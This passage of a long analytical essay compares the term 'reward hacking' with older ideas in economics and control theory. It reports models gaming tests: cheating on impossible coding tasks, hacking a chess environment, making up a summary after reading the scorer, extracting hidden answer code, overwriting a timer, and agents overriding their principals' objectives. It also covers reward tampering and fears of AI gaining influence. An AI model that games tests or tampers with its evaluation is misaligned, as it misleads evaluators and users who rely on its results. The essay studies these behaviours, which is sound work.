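The remedy depends on what taught the model to cheat. If it was a flawed reward, developers can repair the training tasks so that cheating no longer earns reward. If it was something else, that repair may not help. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* suggests working on the model's general dispositions instead, so that it is less intent on appearing successful and more willing to admit that a task is too hard. Testers can also close the loopholes in the test. According to *Every Model Cheats*, one team cut the rate of exploits by 87.7 per cent this way. Closing loopholes makes the test results more trustworthy, but it doesn't show that the model would behave better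 where loopholes remain.

"Reward hacking" is a clear case of jingle under the three-part test for redundancy, because its two senses cover different cases and have different definitions and partly different remedies.

### How the laboratories use the term

OpenAI has kept fairly close to the training sense of "reward hacking". Its page on monitoring models' written reasoning describes reward hacking as happening "in reinforcement learning settings", and a March 2026 post uses the phrase for exploits in training environments. That post also introduced the term "metagaming" for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight mechanisms that are not part of the scenario's story, whether in training, evaluation or use.

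Anthropic uses the term more broadly. The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's abilities and risks, lists reward hacking among the subjects of Anthropic's alignment assessment. For its next large model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic measured "reward hacking" on evaluations separate from the training environments. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online digest of that model's system card, Mythos Preview cheated on impossible coding problems in 37.5 per cent of cases, and in 20 per cent when the prompt told it not to. The corresponding rates for Opus 4.6 were 45 and 37.5 per cent. These are rates of task gaming, and the lower figure for each model is the rate under an instruction like Byrnes's "Don't cheat".

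In an earlier announcement, Anthropic stretched the term even further. A customer-service benchmark had marked Claude Opus 4.5 as failing because the model helped a customer in a way the benchmark's designers hadn't foreseen. Anthropic praised the solution but added, in a passage quoted in the model review *Claude Opus 4.5*, that in other contexts such a path around the intended constraints could count as reward hacking. The solution had lowered the model's score, so the model hadn't exploited the benchmark's scoring.

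Writers outside the two companies also use the term in different ways. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) applies it to exploits of any evaluation mechanism, such as the programs that run a model's tests. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes reward hacking as a strategy that AI systems learn from the measures that training reinforces.

### What the chess study measured

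In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies risky AI behaviour, published a study of language models playing chess. Some reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, hacked the chess environment by default when they were outmatched. Two ordinary chat models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did so only when the researchers nudged them. *Every Model Cheats* reports that o3 hacked the environment in 88 per cent of runs.

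The study called this specification gaming and explained the term with examples of systems that had exploited a flawed reward in training. Its own experiment involved no training. As *Confusion around the term reward hacking* points out, a reader could easily conclude that the study had found something wrong with the models' training objectives, although the study never claimed this. The 88 per cent figure measures what o3 did in a chess environment. OpenAI might have rewarded similar cheating by mistake in training, or it might have rewarded only honest work and still produced a model that would cheat to avoid losing.

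Critics also disagreed over whether the result revealed much about the models. One compared the experiment to hiring landscapers and waving an arm at some branches that need clearing. If they also demolish a white gazebo, you have learned something about them, but if they clear away an unlabelled sculpture made of branches, you have learned only that your instructions were poor. A defender of the study replied that nobody had demanded clear instructions before calling the boat race specification gaming. He thought the chess result was interesting because the instructions were near the point where current models start to go wrong. The critic's objection is a good one against calling o3 untrustworthy on this evidence alone, but it matters less for the narrower finding that o3 behaved differently from GPT-4o.

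To learn what training changes, researchers have to compare models before and after it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* compared four such pairs of open-weight models. The researchers built eight settings in which a model could score highly through an action that its developers or users wouldn't want. In one, a model had to summarise several articles, but one file was empty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the team tested separately from the pairs, read the scoring program, found that it checked only the format, and made up a summary of the missing article.

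In all four pairs, the model trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning gamed its tasks more often than its predecessor did, by 32 to 170 per cent. The smallest increase was in a pair whose earlier model had already been trained on examples of reasoning. Averaged over the models, the rate rose by 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others.

This is much better evidence than the chess study that training matters, but it doesn't show that the training rewards were flawed. The researchers offered two explanations for the large rise in cheating on coding tasks, where much of the training took place. The models may have cheated in training and been rewarded for it, or they may have generalised from honest reasoning. Some of the earlier models also couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat, so part of the increase may reflect greater ability.

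### Does cheating show that models seek reward?

The word "reward" can also lead readers to infer that a model which hacks rewards must be pursuing reward. In a 2022 essay, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that reinforcement learning would not normally produce a system with reward as its main goal. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and those need not include any concern for the reward signal. When language models began to cheat often, people asked Turner whether he had been wrong. He nearly agreed, but then decided that the term "reward hacking" had misled everyone, including him.

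Turner starts from the 2016 definition of reward hacking, which covers both interfering with a reward signal and finding an unintended solution to a task. He argues that almost all the cheating seen in models up to 2025 was of the second kind. A model that writes the expected answers straight into its code has found a bad way to pass the tests. It would be a "reward optimizer" in his sense only if it reliably preferred getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. He cites an Anthropic experiment that tried to lead Claude, step by step, to modify its own reward function. Claude almost never did so.

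A model may mention reward in its written reasoning, but Turner doesn't think that proves it is pursuing reward. The model might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what people write about AI systems. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a reward optimizer unless someone sets out to make one, but he is less confident than he was in 2022. Language models now know the concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen reasoning that aims at it.

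Some of Turner's critics accept most of his argument but still worry. One agrees that o3 wouldn't seize control of its reward signal if it could, but thinks it does try to "solve the task", sometimes with tricks that training never rewarded. For o3, tampering with the testing code seems to count as solving the task, so what it pursues may be closer to reward than to what people want. Another critic described a model that was asked to minimise a program's running time and overwrote the timer so that it returned zero, which looks more like tampering with the measurement than exploiting a loophole in the task. A third person replied that the timer is only an input to the reward function, like a camera. But Everitt and colleagues class false inputs as reward tampering, so if a training reward depended on such a timer, overwriting it might not count as harmless under Turner's distinction.

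A model's behaviour alone rarely shows whether it is pursuing the grader's approval or the intended objective. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains that both aims produce the same actions whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Apollo therefore trains models on synthetic documents that change their beliefs about what the grader rewards, so that the two aims lead to different actions.

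*Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a 2026 forum post, distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit" and argues that the cheating people notice in everyday coding is mostly reflex. A user can tell a model not to pretend it has finished a job, and the model will acknowledge this and then do it again, which is unlikely behavior for a model seeking the user's approval. One of the researchers behind Apollo's study objected that models do adapt to what they believe the grader wants. The post's writer said he was already convinced of that, but the two still disagreed about how much this adaptation explains what models do in ordinary use, where no grader is present.

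### Scoring the cheating

METR's later work shows that a tester can need a policy on cheating without knowing what caused it. In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR (2026) defines "cheating" only in terms of the test and its rules, as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

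METR wanted to estimate the model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. METR measures length by the time a skilled person needs for the task. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
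| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts 11.3 hours roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Each method has a weakness. Counting cheating attempts as failures can underestimate the model's ability, because it might also have been able to do the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval in that row is so wide.

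METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research tasks. It also believed that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a different prompt might have led to different estimates for the same model.

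## Which of these ideas did economics already have?

People gamed measures of their work long before language models cheated on tests. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography classes the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. Holmstrom and Milgrom mentioned her case in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which explains why pay for measurable results can backfire. Economists and management researchers had already been writing about such behaviour for years, so some alignment labels may be new names for their ideas.

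### Hidden actions and hidden types

Economists call someone who acts on another person's behalf an agent, and the other person the principal. When a homeowner hires a builder, she is the principal and the builder is the agent. The Alignment Forum's *Principal-Agent Problems* entry describes a principal-agent problem as delegation in which the agent has an incentive to make choices the principal wouldn't want.

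In "moral hazard", the agent does something that the principal can't fully observe, such as working slowly while the homeowner is out. In "adverse selection", the agent knows something relevant that the principal doesn't, such as that he has never fitted a kitchen, before the two make an agreement.

Moral hazard can arise even when nobody uses a bad measure. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) summarises Bengt Holmstrom's 1982 result about teams. Suppose two partners split their income equally, and an extra hour of work by one of them would bring in £20 but cost her the equivalent of £12 in tiredness and lost leisure. The extra hour would benefit the partnership as a whole, but she would receive only £10, so she goes home. Holmstrom showed that if effort is hidden and the team must share out exactly what it earns, there is generally no sharing rule that leads everyone to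 work as much as would be best for the group.

Reward hacking overlaps only in part with moral hazard, because it doesn't require a hidden action. OpenAI's researchers could watch the CoastRunners boat turn in circles, but the score didn't depend on whether it finished the race.

Adverse selection is closer to goal misgeneralization. The parcel robots that learned "follow the label" and "go east" resemble two job applicants with identical references, because they get the same training scores. A model that behaves well only during tests fits adverse selection even better. But an employer picks from applicants who already exist, whereas training creates the policy. The east-gate robot also has no private knowledge of its type for an interview to reveal.

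*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) claims a larger overlap. It argues that alignment researchers coined new terms for scheming, which was already defined in mechanism design, the branch of economics about designing rules for self-interested participants.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Kerr

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. For example, a central bank might notice that spending rises and falls with the amount of money in bank accounts. If it then restricts those accounts to control spending, banks and their customers may find other ways to lend and pay, and the old relationship weakens. The popular wording of Goodhart's law, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, comes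 from a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

The social scientist Donald Campbell made a related argument in 1976. The more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. Under normal teaching, for example, school tests can be a good guide to what pupils know. When high scores become the aim of teaching, the scores become less informative and the teaching gets worse.

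Steven Kerr's 1975 paper *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* describes the same idea as specification gaming, but in people in organizations instead of trained systems. In one of his examples, universities hope that professors will teach well but reward them mainly for research and publications. Kerr blamed the reward system and not the professors, who were responding sensibly to it. Likewise, the scanning robot's learning worked, and it failed because its reward was wrong.

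Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied to Kerr that organizations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once. A police department, for instance, may also have to do something like social work. In such cases, they argued, a sophisticated organization may need to reward one thing while hoping for another. An odd reward is therefore not always its designer's mistake, a point that lists of specification gaming mostly leave out.

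In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four variants. The table applies them to the warehouse and adds a plausible remedy for each.

| Variant | Why the proxy fails | Warehouse example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy includes some noise, so the highest scores are partly luck | The manager picks the robot with yesterday's best score, but it had unusually short routes | Measure for longer |
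| Extremal | The proxy tracks the goal over the usual range but not at extreme values | More scans normally mean more deliveries, but not at 1,800 scans an hour | Limit how hard the system optimizes |
| Causal | The proxy and the goal move together, but the proxy doesn't cause the goal | Busy days are noisy, so the engineers reward noise | Find out what causes deliveries |
| Adversarial | Someone with another goal exploits the proxy | A supplier tunes its robots to pass the buyer's acceptance test | Keep the test secret, or vary it |

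The four variants need different remedies, so separating them refines the idea rather than just renaming it. A longer trial would help with lucky scores but not with a robot at the scanner. Some of the variants have older names. Statisticians know the regressional kind as regression to the mean, and the causal kind is the familiar mistake of treating correlation as causation. Manheim and Garrabrant's contribution was to show that "Goodhart's law" had come to cover all of them, which is a case of jingle.

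### Ten hours and two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom explained how rewarding one part of a job can ruin the rest. Suppose someone willingly works ten hours a day and divides the hours between quantity, which the employer can count, and care, which it can't. The value of the day's work is the hours spent on quantity multiplied by the hours spent on care, so neither is worth anything without the other.

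| Hours on quantity | Hours on care | Value to the employer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 7 | 3 | 21 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

If the employer pays a fixed wage and asks for an even split, the worker has no reason to refuse, and the day is worth 25. If it pays for quantity alone, the worker earns most by spending all ten hours on quantity, and the day is worth 0.

In the general model, the agent chooses how much effort t to spend on each task. The effort costs the agent C(t) and brings the principal B(t). The principal can't see t, so she pays according to signals x, which reflect the effort plus random error ε:

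x = μ(t) + ε

wage = α·x + β

Here β is the fixed part of the wage, and α contains a bonus rate for each signal. The agent chooses the effort that maximizes the expected bonus minus its cost, α·μ(t) − C(t). The principal anticipates this choice and sets the bonuses to make the total gain to both of them as large as possible:

B(t) − C(t) − ½ r α·Σα

The last term is the cost of making a cautious agent's income depend on luck. It rises with the agent's risk aversion, r, and with the errors in the signals, which Σ describes. The fixed wage β drops out because it only moves money between the two people.

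Now suppose there are two tasks and only task 1 has a signal. If the principal wants some effort on both, the best bonus for task 1 is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on each task, and σ₁² is the variance of the error in the signal. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly extra effort on each task becomes more costly. If effort on one task makes effort on the other more costly, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus should be lower. If it makes effort on the other less costly, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be higher.

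In the ten-hour example, an hour is equally tiring on either task, so C₁₁, C₁₂ and C₂₂ are all equal. The formula then reduces to α₁ = B₁ − B₂. When the hours are split evenly, an extra hour on either task would add 5 to the value, so the best bonus is 5 − 5 = 0.

Holmstrom and Milgrom proved a similar result for a builder renovating a house. The homeowner can check whether the builder finishes on time, but she can't measure his courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without them. The best contract pays a fixed wage even if the builder doesn't mind risk. In their model, a bonus for finishing on time would lead him to work longer, but he would spend all of that time on speed.

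This example closely matches reward hacking. The signal is the proxy, the split of hours is the policy's behaviour, and the day's value is the true return. Moving from an even split to ten hours of quantity doubles the proxy and destroys the value, so the proxy and the true return form a "hackable" pair in Skalse and colleagues' sense.

Some of the remedies from economics also apply to AI. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggested giving easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. They also suggested restricting what workers may do when their performance is hard to judge. AI testers use a similar restriction when they block a model's access to the program that scores it.

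Their advice to pay a fixed wage is harder to apply to AI. It depends on their assumption that people enjoy working up to a point and will follow instructions when they have nothing to lose by it. A reinforcement learning system that starts from random parameters has no such tendency to do useful work, and it can't learn any from a reward that is the same for every action. A pre-trained language model is more like the worker they assume because it can already do useful things on request, so its developers can leave a badly measured task unrewarded.

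The model is also less precise about tampering. Holmstrom and Milgrom mentioned the manipulation of accounting figures, and noted that one can choose the cost of manipulation so that the best bonus is the same as in their model of random error. The difference between manipulation and random error may then not matter for setting pay, but it still matters to an engineer choosing a fix.

### The multitask model with an AI as the agent

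Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this model to AI systems directly. They assume that good output has many separate qualities, that an evaluation covers only some of them, and that the system has limited resources to divide among them. For each quality they define a distortion index D:

D = λ(r/w) + (1 − λ) if the evaluation covers the quality

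D = 1 − λ if it doesn't

Here w is the quality's true importance, r is its weight in the evaluation, and λ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the evaluation drives the system's behaviour. Qualities outside the evaluation always have the lowest index and receive too little effort.

Wang and Huang acknowledge that this conclusion is a case of Holmstrom and Milgrom's. They add that developers can often calculate r, because they can inspect the program that gives the reward, whereas employers rarely know exactly how a measure of human performance responds to each kind of effort. Developers might therefore be able to predict, before releasing a model, where it will cut corners. They would still have to estimate w by asking experts or users.

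A quality can receive too little effort even when its weight in the evaluation exceeds its true importance, because the system's total effort is limited. Their prediction that such a quality always receives too much therefore needs correcting. Suppose accuracy, clarity and friendliness matter equally, with w = 1 and λ = 0.5, and each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. Ideally, each would get a third of the effort. If the evaluation weights clarity at 1.2 and friendliness at 5 and ignores accuracy, the system spends about 86 per cent of its effort on friendliness and only 12 per cent on clarity, well below the ideal third.

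They also argue that giving a model more tools makes reward hacking worse, because tools interact and each interaction can go wrong in its own way. If every pair of tools interacts, ten tools give at least 55 qualities to check and a hundred tools give at least 5,050. A team that can do five checks per tool would cover 50 of the 55, but only 500 of the 5,050. This is a good reason to worry about complicated systems, although the count gives every quality equal weight and so doesn't measure how much of what matters goes unchecked.

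Wang and Huang conjecture that sufficiently capable systems will move from a "Goodhart regime", in which they game an evaluation, to a "Campbell regime", in which they degrade the evaluation itself. These are close to gaming and tampering, but the names don't fit Campbell's own idea well, because a standard example of Campbell's law is a teacher who spends all year on exam technique, which involves no tampering.

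### Contracts with gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) uses the economics of incomplete contracts to explain why people write rewards that leave out things they care about. A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every possible situation, but real contracts never do. For example, a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

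Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match the reasons contracts have gaps with the reasons rewards are flawed. People can't foresee everything, and careful drafting or engineering takes effort. Some things can't be put into a contract because a court couldn't verify them, much as engineers can't yet build a reward for some of the things they value. People also sometimes leave a gap on purpose and expect to fill it when they know more. The two researchers conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable.

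Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use "misalignment" as the general term for many problems that AI researchers have named separately, including reward hacking, harmful side effects, differences between training and use, unfair hiring algorithms, and systems that resist being switched off. The shared name lets AI researchers draw on a large body of economic theory, but it can also lead to the jingle fallacy, the assumption that things are the same because they have the same name. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield define a misaligned AI as one that acts on a reward function that differs from people's true welfare. The east-gate robot's reward function matched what the company wanted, so a theory about such differences doesn't explain why it went east.

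From contract theory they import several proposals:

- If a contract can't cover everything, it can help to "sell the firm to the agent", so that the agent keeps the profits. Fast-food companies do something similar. Holmstrom and Milgrom reported that franchisees paid at most 10 per cent of sales in royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. For AI, designers could add information about wider results to a narrow reward, such as the effect of a photo-tagging system on a social network's reputation.
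- Designers of a self-driving car may need to reward speed less than they could, because they can't reliably reward consideration for other drivers. This is the multitask result.
- Employers can treat education as a sign of ability if it costs less able people more effort. In the same way, a system's willingness to ask for human input might be a sign of alignment, since correction costs a badly aligned system more. But it could cheat by asking only about decisions on which it already agrees with people.

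The main idea that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow comes from law. Suppose a robot is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room, and a vase is in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because its reward function doesn't account for vases. A person whose contract covered only boxes would still walk around the vase, because courts, customs and her own sense of shame supply terms that the contract leaves out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need AI systems that can consult such norms too.

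*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes itself as mostly a conceptual framework, which is fair because someone still needs to turn each proposal into an algorithm and test it.

### Does the economic literature make AI look safer?

In 2019 the economist Robin Hanson used agency theory to argue against a well-known warning in Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano said that none of his concerns were new. He expected machine learning to make people much better at reaching goals they can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, than goals they can't, such as less crime. Society would then drift towards the measurable ones. He also feared that training would produce systems that seek influence, because doing well in training is a good way to gain it. People might eventually lose control altogether.

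Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, replied that the economic literature on agents didn't support this. Agents can earn "agency rents", extra income they get because principals and rival agents can't see everything they know and do. Hanson thought it plausible that if AI systems did twice as much, rents and losses would also roughly double, leaving people better off overall. He pointed out that economic models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still tend to find modest losses. He also doubted that a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers would do worse with cleverer ones. He thought anyone who expected AI to be radically different should have to show why.

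In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, Armstrong (2019) objected that Hanson assumed institutions or rivals could keep powerful AI systems in check. Human agents do betray their principals when they can get away with it.

Carlier and Davidson then went through the literature and asked Christiano what he had meant. They report in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020) that he didn't expect unusually large rents, but thought AI systems might earn ordinary ones and use them over time to gain more influence than people have. Agency models measure the rents but not what the agent does with them. If an employee buys a gun with his wages and later shoots his employer, the shooting isn't an agency cost in the model.

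They also found that in most models, the principal knows every action open to the agent. These models therefore exclude by assumption the accidents that worry many AI researchers, which happen because the designers overlooked a harmful action. Even after talking to several contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal could be less rational than the agent.

Hanson replied in the comments that critics can accuse any theory of relying on assumptions. He added that employers are also unaware of much that their employees might do, so if this unawareness mattered a great deal, models that leave it out would already explain human cases badly.

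He has a point about the burden of argument, but the modest losses in the literature are weaker evidence than they look. A perfectly rational agent in these models chooses the best option from a list the economist wrote in advance, so greater intelligence can't add a new option such as circling in a lagoon. The models also normally assume that the principal offers the best contract available. In the ten-hour example, the employer loses everything if it pays for quantity and nothing if it pays a fixed wage. A theory that assumes the employer chooses the right contract can't show how often designers will choose the wrong reward.

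### How a model differs from an employee

A contract gives an employee reasons to act differently without changing her existing preferences, whereas training changes an AI system's policy itself. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield noted this difference and said a designer and an AI system share the same goal in principle, an idea that work on "assistance games" develops. They thought strategic conflict could still arise once a system had a reward function that differed from what people wanted.

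Wages differ from rewards too. An employee can save her pay and spend it on something else, while a reward in training is only a score. Carlier and Davidson suggested that computing power could serve as wages for a system that had a use for it. An employee can also turn down a job or leave it, so her employer has to offer terms she will accept. A model in training can't do either, and no court enforces its reward function.

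A commenter on Carlier and Davidson's post thought that enforcement was irrelevant. He argued that people set an AI system's motivations directly instead of signing a contract with it, so the "contract" enforces itself. That would be true if training reliably gave a system the goal that its reward function describes, but it didn't for the east-gate robot.

The comparison with an employee works better for a company that uses a model somebody else trained. In *Of Models and Tin-Men* (2023), Phelps and Ranson argued that pre-trained language models come with dispositions the user didn't choose, so the usual principal-agent problem returns. They report that agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principals' objectives in a simple online shopping task.

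A contract gives an agent an incentive only if the agent's policy can respond to it. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) therefore measures this response instead of assuming it. For personal assistants that run for weeks, it treats reputation and keeping memories as possible incentives.

The theory applies most directly where the parties are people and companies. *Delegation Rights* (2026) uses incomplete contracts to analyze whether the user or the platform should control an AI agent that acts on the user's account. Both parties can own things, negotiate and go to court, so the usual assumptions hold.

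### What economists added in 2025 and 2026

In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) still describe reward specification as closely analogous to incomplete contracts. They infer that although AI agents are optimizers, nobody can be sure what they are optimizing. An incomplete reward explains only part of that uncertainty, because training can also go wrong when the reward is complete.

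*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025), another paper by economists, studies programs that sort cases into classes. Suppose a missed disease does more harm than a false alarm. An engineer might make missed diseases count for more in training, so that the program's objective matches the doctor's. The paper shows that such adjustments give the program the right incentive when it chooses an answer, but can weaken its incentive to learn what distinguishes the cases. In the two applications examined, it was better to train the program without regard to the human objective and adjust its predictions afterwards, according to a summary from MIT's Shaping the Future of Work initiative. A reward that matches what people want can therefore be the wrong one to train on, even though it closes the gap between proxy and goal. Engineers probably wouldn't have guessed this from the older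 theory.

The table grades each economic idea against its nearest alignment label.

| Older idea | Alignment label | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerr's rewarding A while hoping for B | Specification gaming | Same idea | The reward favours something its designer didn't want |
| Multitask distortion | Reward hacking without tampering | Same idea | Effort moves to whatever the measure counts |
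| Goodhart's law | Reward hacking | Partial match | It also covers relationships that break down when nobody receives a reward |
| Campbell's law | Reward hacking and reward tampering | Partial match | It doesn't separate gaming a measure from corrupting it |
| Moral hazard | Reward hacking | Partial match | It requires a hidden action but not a bad measure |
| Incomplete contract | Outer misalignment | Partial match | The causes are similar, but courts and customs fill the gaps for people |
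| Adverse selection | Goal misgeneralization | Partial match | Tests fail to separate the types, but training creates the type |
| No close counterpart | Mesa-optimizer | New | The training algorithm produces another optimizer with an objective nobody wrote |

Alignment researchers have long known about the strongest matches with economics. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), for example, credits principal-agent economics with showing how optimizing a measurable proxy can lead an agent away from the principal's aims. The matches are weakest for inner misalignment and goal misgeneralization. Economists usually advise changing the contract, but that doesn't address the east-gate robot's failure, because its contract was already right.

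## Which of these ideas did control theory already have?

Control theory is the mathematics of steering a system towards a target by measuring and correcting it. Several alignment ideas have counterparts there that are more than fifty years old. Unlike economists, who study agents with wishes of their own, control engineers build the agent themselves. They have long known that a machine can hold the wrong quantity steady, or fail when its surroundings change.

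### A thermostat in the wrong place

A feedback loop has four parts. With a thermostat, the target is the 20 degrees set on the dial, and the sensor is a thermometer. The controller is the rule that turns the heater up when the thermometer reads below the target. The controlled system, which engineers call the "plant", is the room with its heater.

Suppose the installer mounts the thermometer beside the heater, where the air is four degrees warmer than in the rest of the room:

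reading = room temperature + 4

The controller heats until the thermometer beside the heater reads 20, but the rest of the room stays at 16. The controller is working correctly, so a better one would only hold the room at 16 more steadily. The owner could turn the dial up to 24, but on a cold night the heater runs harder and the air beside it may be six degrees warmer than the room instead of four, so the room would settle at 18. Moving the thermometer away from the heater is the lasting repair, because its reading would then match the room's temperature.

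A flawed reward, such as the scanning robot's count of scans, has the same structure. But the thermostat fails only because its installer made a mistake. A controller that learned to blow warm air at the thermometer would be closer to reward hacking, and Everitt and colleagues would call this tampering with the input.

A trained robot belongs to two loops, one during training and one in use.

| Part | Thermostat | Robot in training | Robot in use |
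|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 20 degrees, on the dial | The highest possible score | None that anyone wrote down |
| Sensor | Thermometer | Reward function | Camera |
| Controller | Heating rule | Training algorithm | Policy |
| Controlled system | Room and heater | Policy | Robot's body and the warehouse |

Now put the thermometer in the right place and change the building instead. Suppose a unit that can both heat and cool checks the room every ten minutes. It multiplies the gap between target and room by a fixed number *k* and delivers that much power. Each unit of power changes the room by *b* degrees. If no heat leaks out,

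next gap = (1 − *bk*) × present gap

The engineers chose *k* = 1.6 for a flat where *b* is 0.5, so each correction leaves a fifth of the gap. A room that starts at 16 degrees, 4 below the 20-degree target, is 0.8 degrees short after one correction and 0.16 after two. In a smaller room, where *b* is 1.5, the same controller multiplies the gap by −1.4 each time. The room goes from 16 degrees to 25.6, then to about 12.2, and the swings keep growing.

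The target and the thermometer are correct, and the failure comes entirely from a distribution shift. Alignment researchers would call this a capability failure, like the robot that hits a shelf on a shiny floor, because the controller isn't competently pursuing some other temperature.

### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), saw that a wrong target could cause problems well beyond heating. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he imagined a bottle factory whose program maximizes productivity. The owner may go bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles he can't sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

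Wiener also gives the example of a learning machine that decides when to launch weapons. Its builders would have to train it on war games, because enough real wars to learn from would probably kill everyone. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points while sacrificing the country's survival. Wiener wanted people to make sure the purpose they put into a machine was the one they really desired, "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

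This is the same idea as outer misalignment, as alignment writers acknowledge. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) traces the concern behind the field back at least to this article.

Wiener also said that a wrong purpose is most dangerous when people can't step in before the machine has finished, a condition that the later labels leave out. Human supervision is a feedback loop, and it needs information as well as an off switch. He compared a supervisor without information to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because signals about their position don't reach the brain. The owner of the 16-degree room gets this information within the hour, by feeling cold, while the owner of the bottle factory gets it half a year late.

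A supervisor who waits for mistakes is at a disadvantage, even if they respond quickly. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) illustrates this with how a cow regulates its temperature. A centre in the cow's brain generates more heat when the blood cools, but it can respond only after the blood has cooled. Nerves in the skin detect cold air and trigger the response before that happens. By the same reasoning, retraining a model after it misbehaves can't prevent the first misbehaviour.

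The machines in Wiener's examples pursue the purpose people gave them. He didn't describe a machine that learns a different purpose from correct feedback, so he anticipated the scanning robot but not the east-gate robot.

### From behaviour back to objective

In optimal control, an engineer writes down a performance index, a formula that scores a system's behaviour, and calculates the control law that gives the best score. In *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a 1965 report for NASA, Obermayer and Muckler wrote that in practice designers tried one index after another until the controller looked good, so the real criterion was their own judgement. Engineers had to define "optimal" mathematically, which Obermayer and Muckler thought they could do only imperfectly, and anyone who designs a reward function has the same problem.

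In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) reversed the usual calculation by starting with a control law and seeking every performance index for which it is optimal. Bellman and Kalaba (1963) had already posed a similar problem in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*.

To see what such an inference can recover, let *x* be the room's distance from its target and *u* the rate at which the unit changes it. Suppose the index is

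cost = ∫ (*q x*² + *r u*²) d*t*

where *q* is the price of discomfort and *r* the price of effort. The best law is *u* = −√(*q*/*r*) *x*. An engineer who finds a unit following *u* = −2*x* can infer that *q* is four times *r*, but not how large either one is. The index could also contain an extra term, 2*sxu*, for any number *s*. Over a run that ends at the target, this term adds up to −*s* times the square of the starting distance, whatever the unit does on the way, so it leaves the best law unchanged. Potential-based shaping rewards are harmless for the same reason.

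Without restrictions, the inverse problem has too many solutions to be useful. Obermayer and Muckler noted that every control system, even an unstable one, is optimal under some loss function. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) proved that every linear system whose feedback depends only on its current state is optimal for some quadratic index, provided the index may include a product of state and control. Alignment researchers ran into the same problem when the objective they inferred for a robot included driving into shelves.

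Kalman made the question informative by restricting it to linear systems with constant coefficients, a single control variable, a fully measurable state and quadratic costs. Under those assumptions, a stable law is optimal if and only if a quantity called the return difference has an absolute value of at least one at every frequency. Roughly, this means that feedback never amplifies the effect of variations in the components. Some laws fail this test, so we learn something about a controller when it passes.

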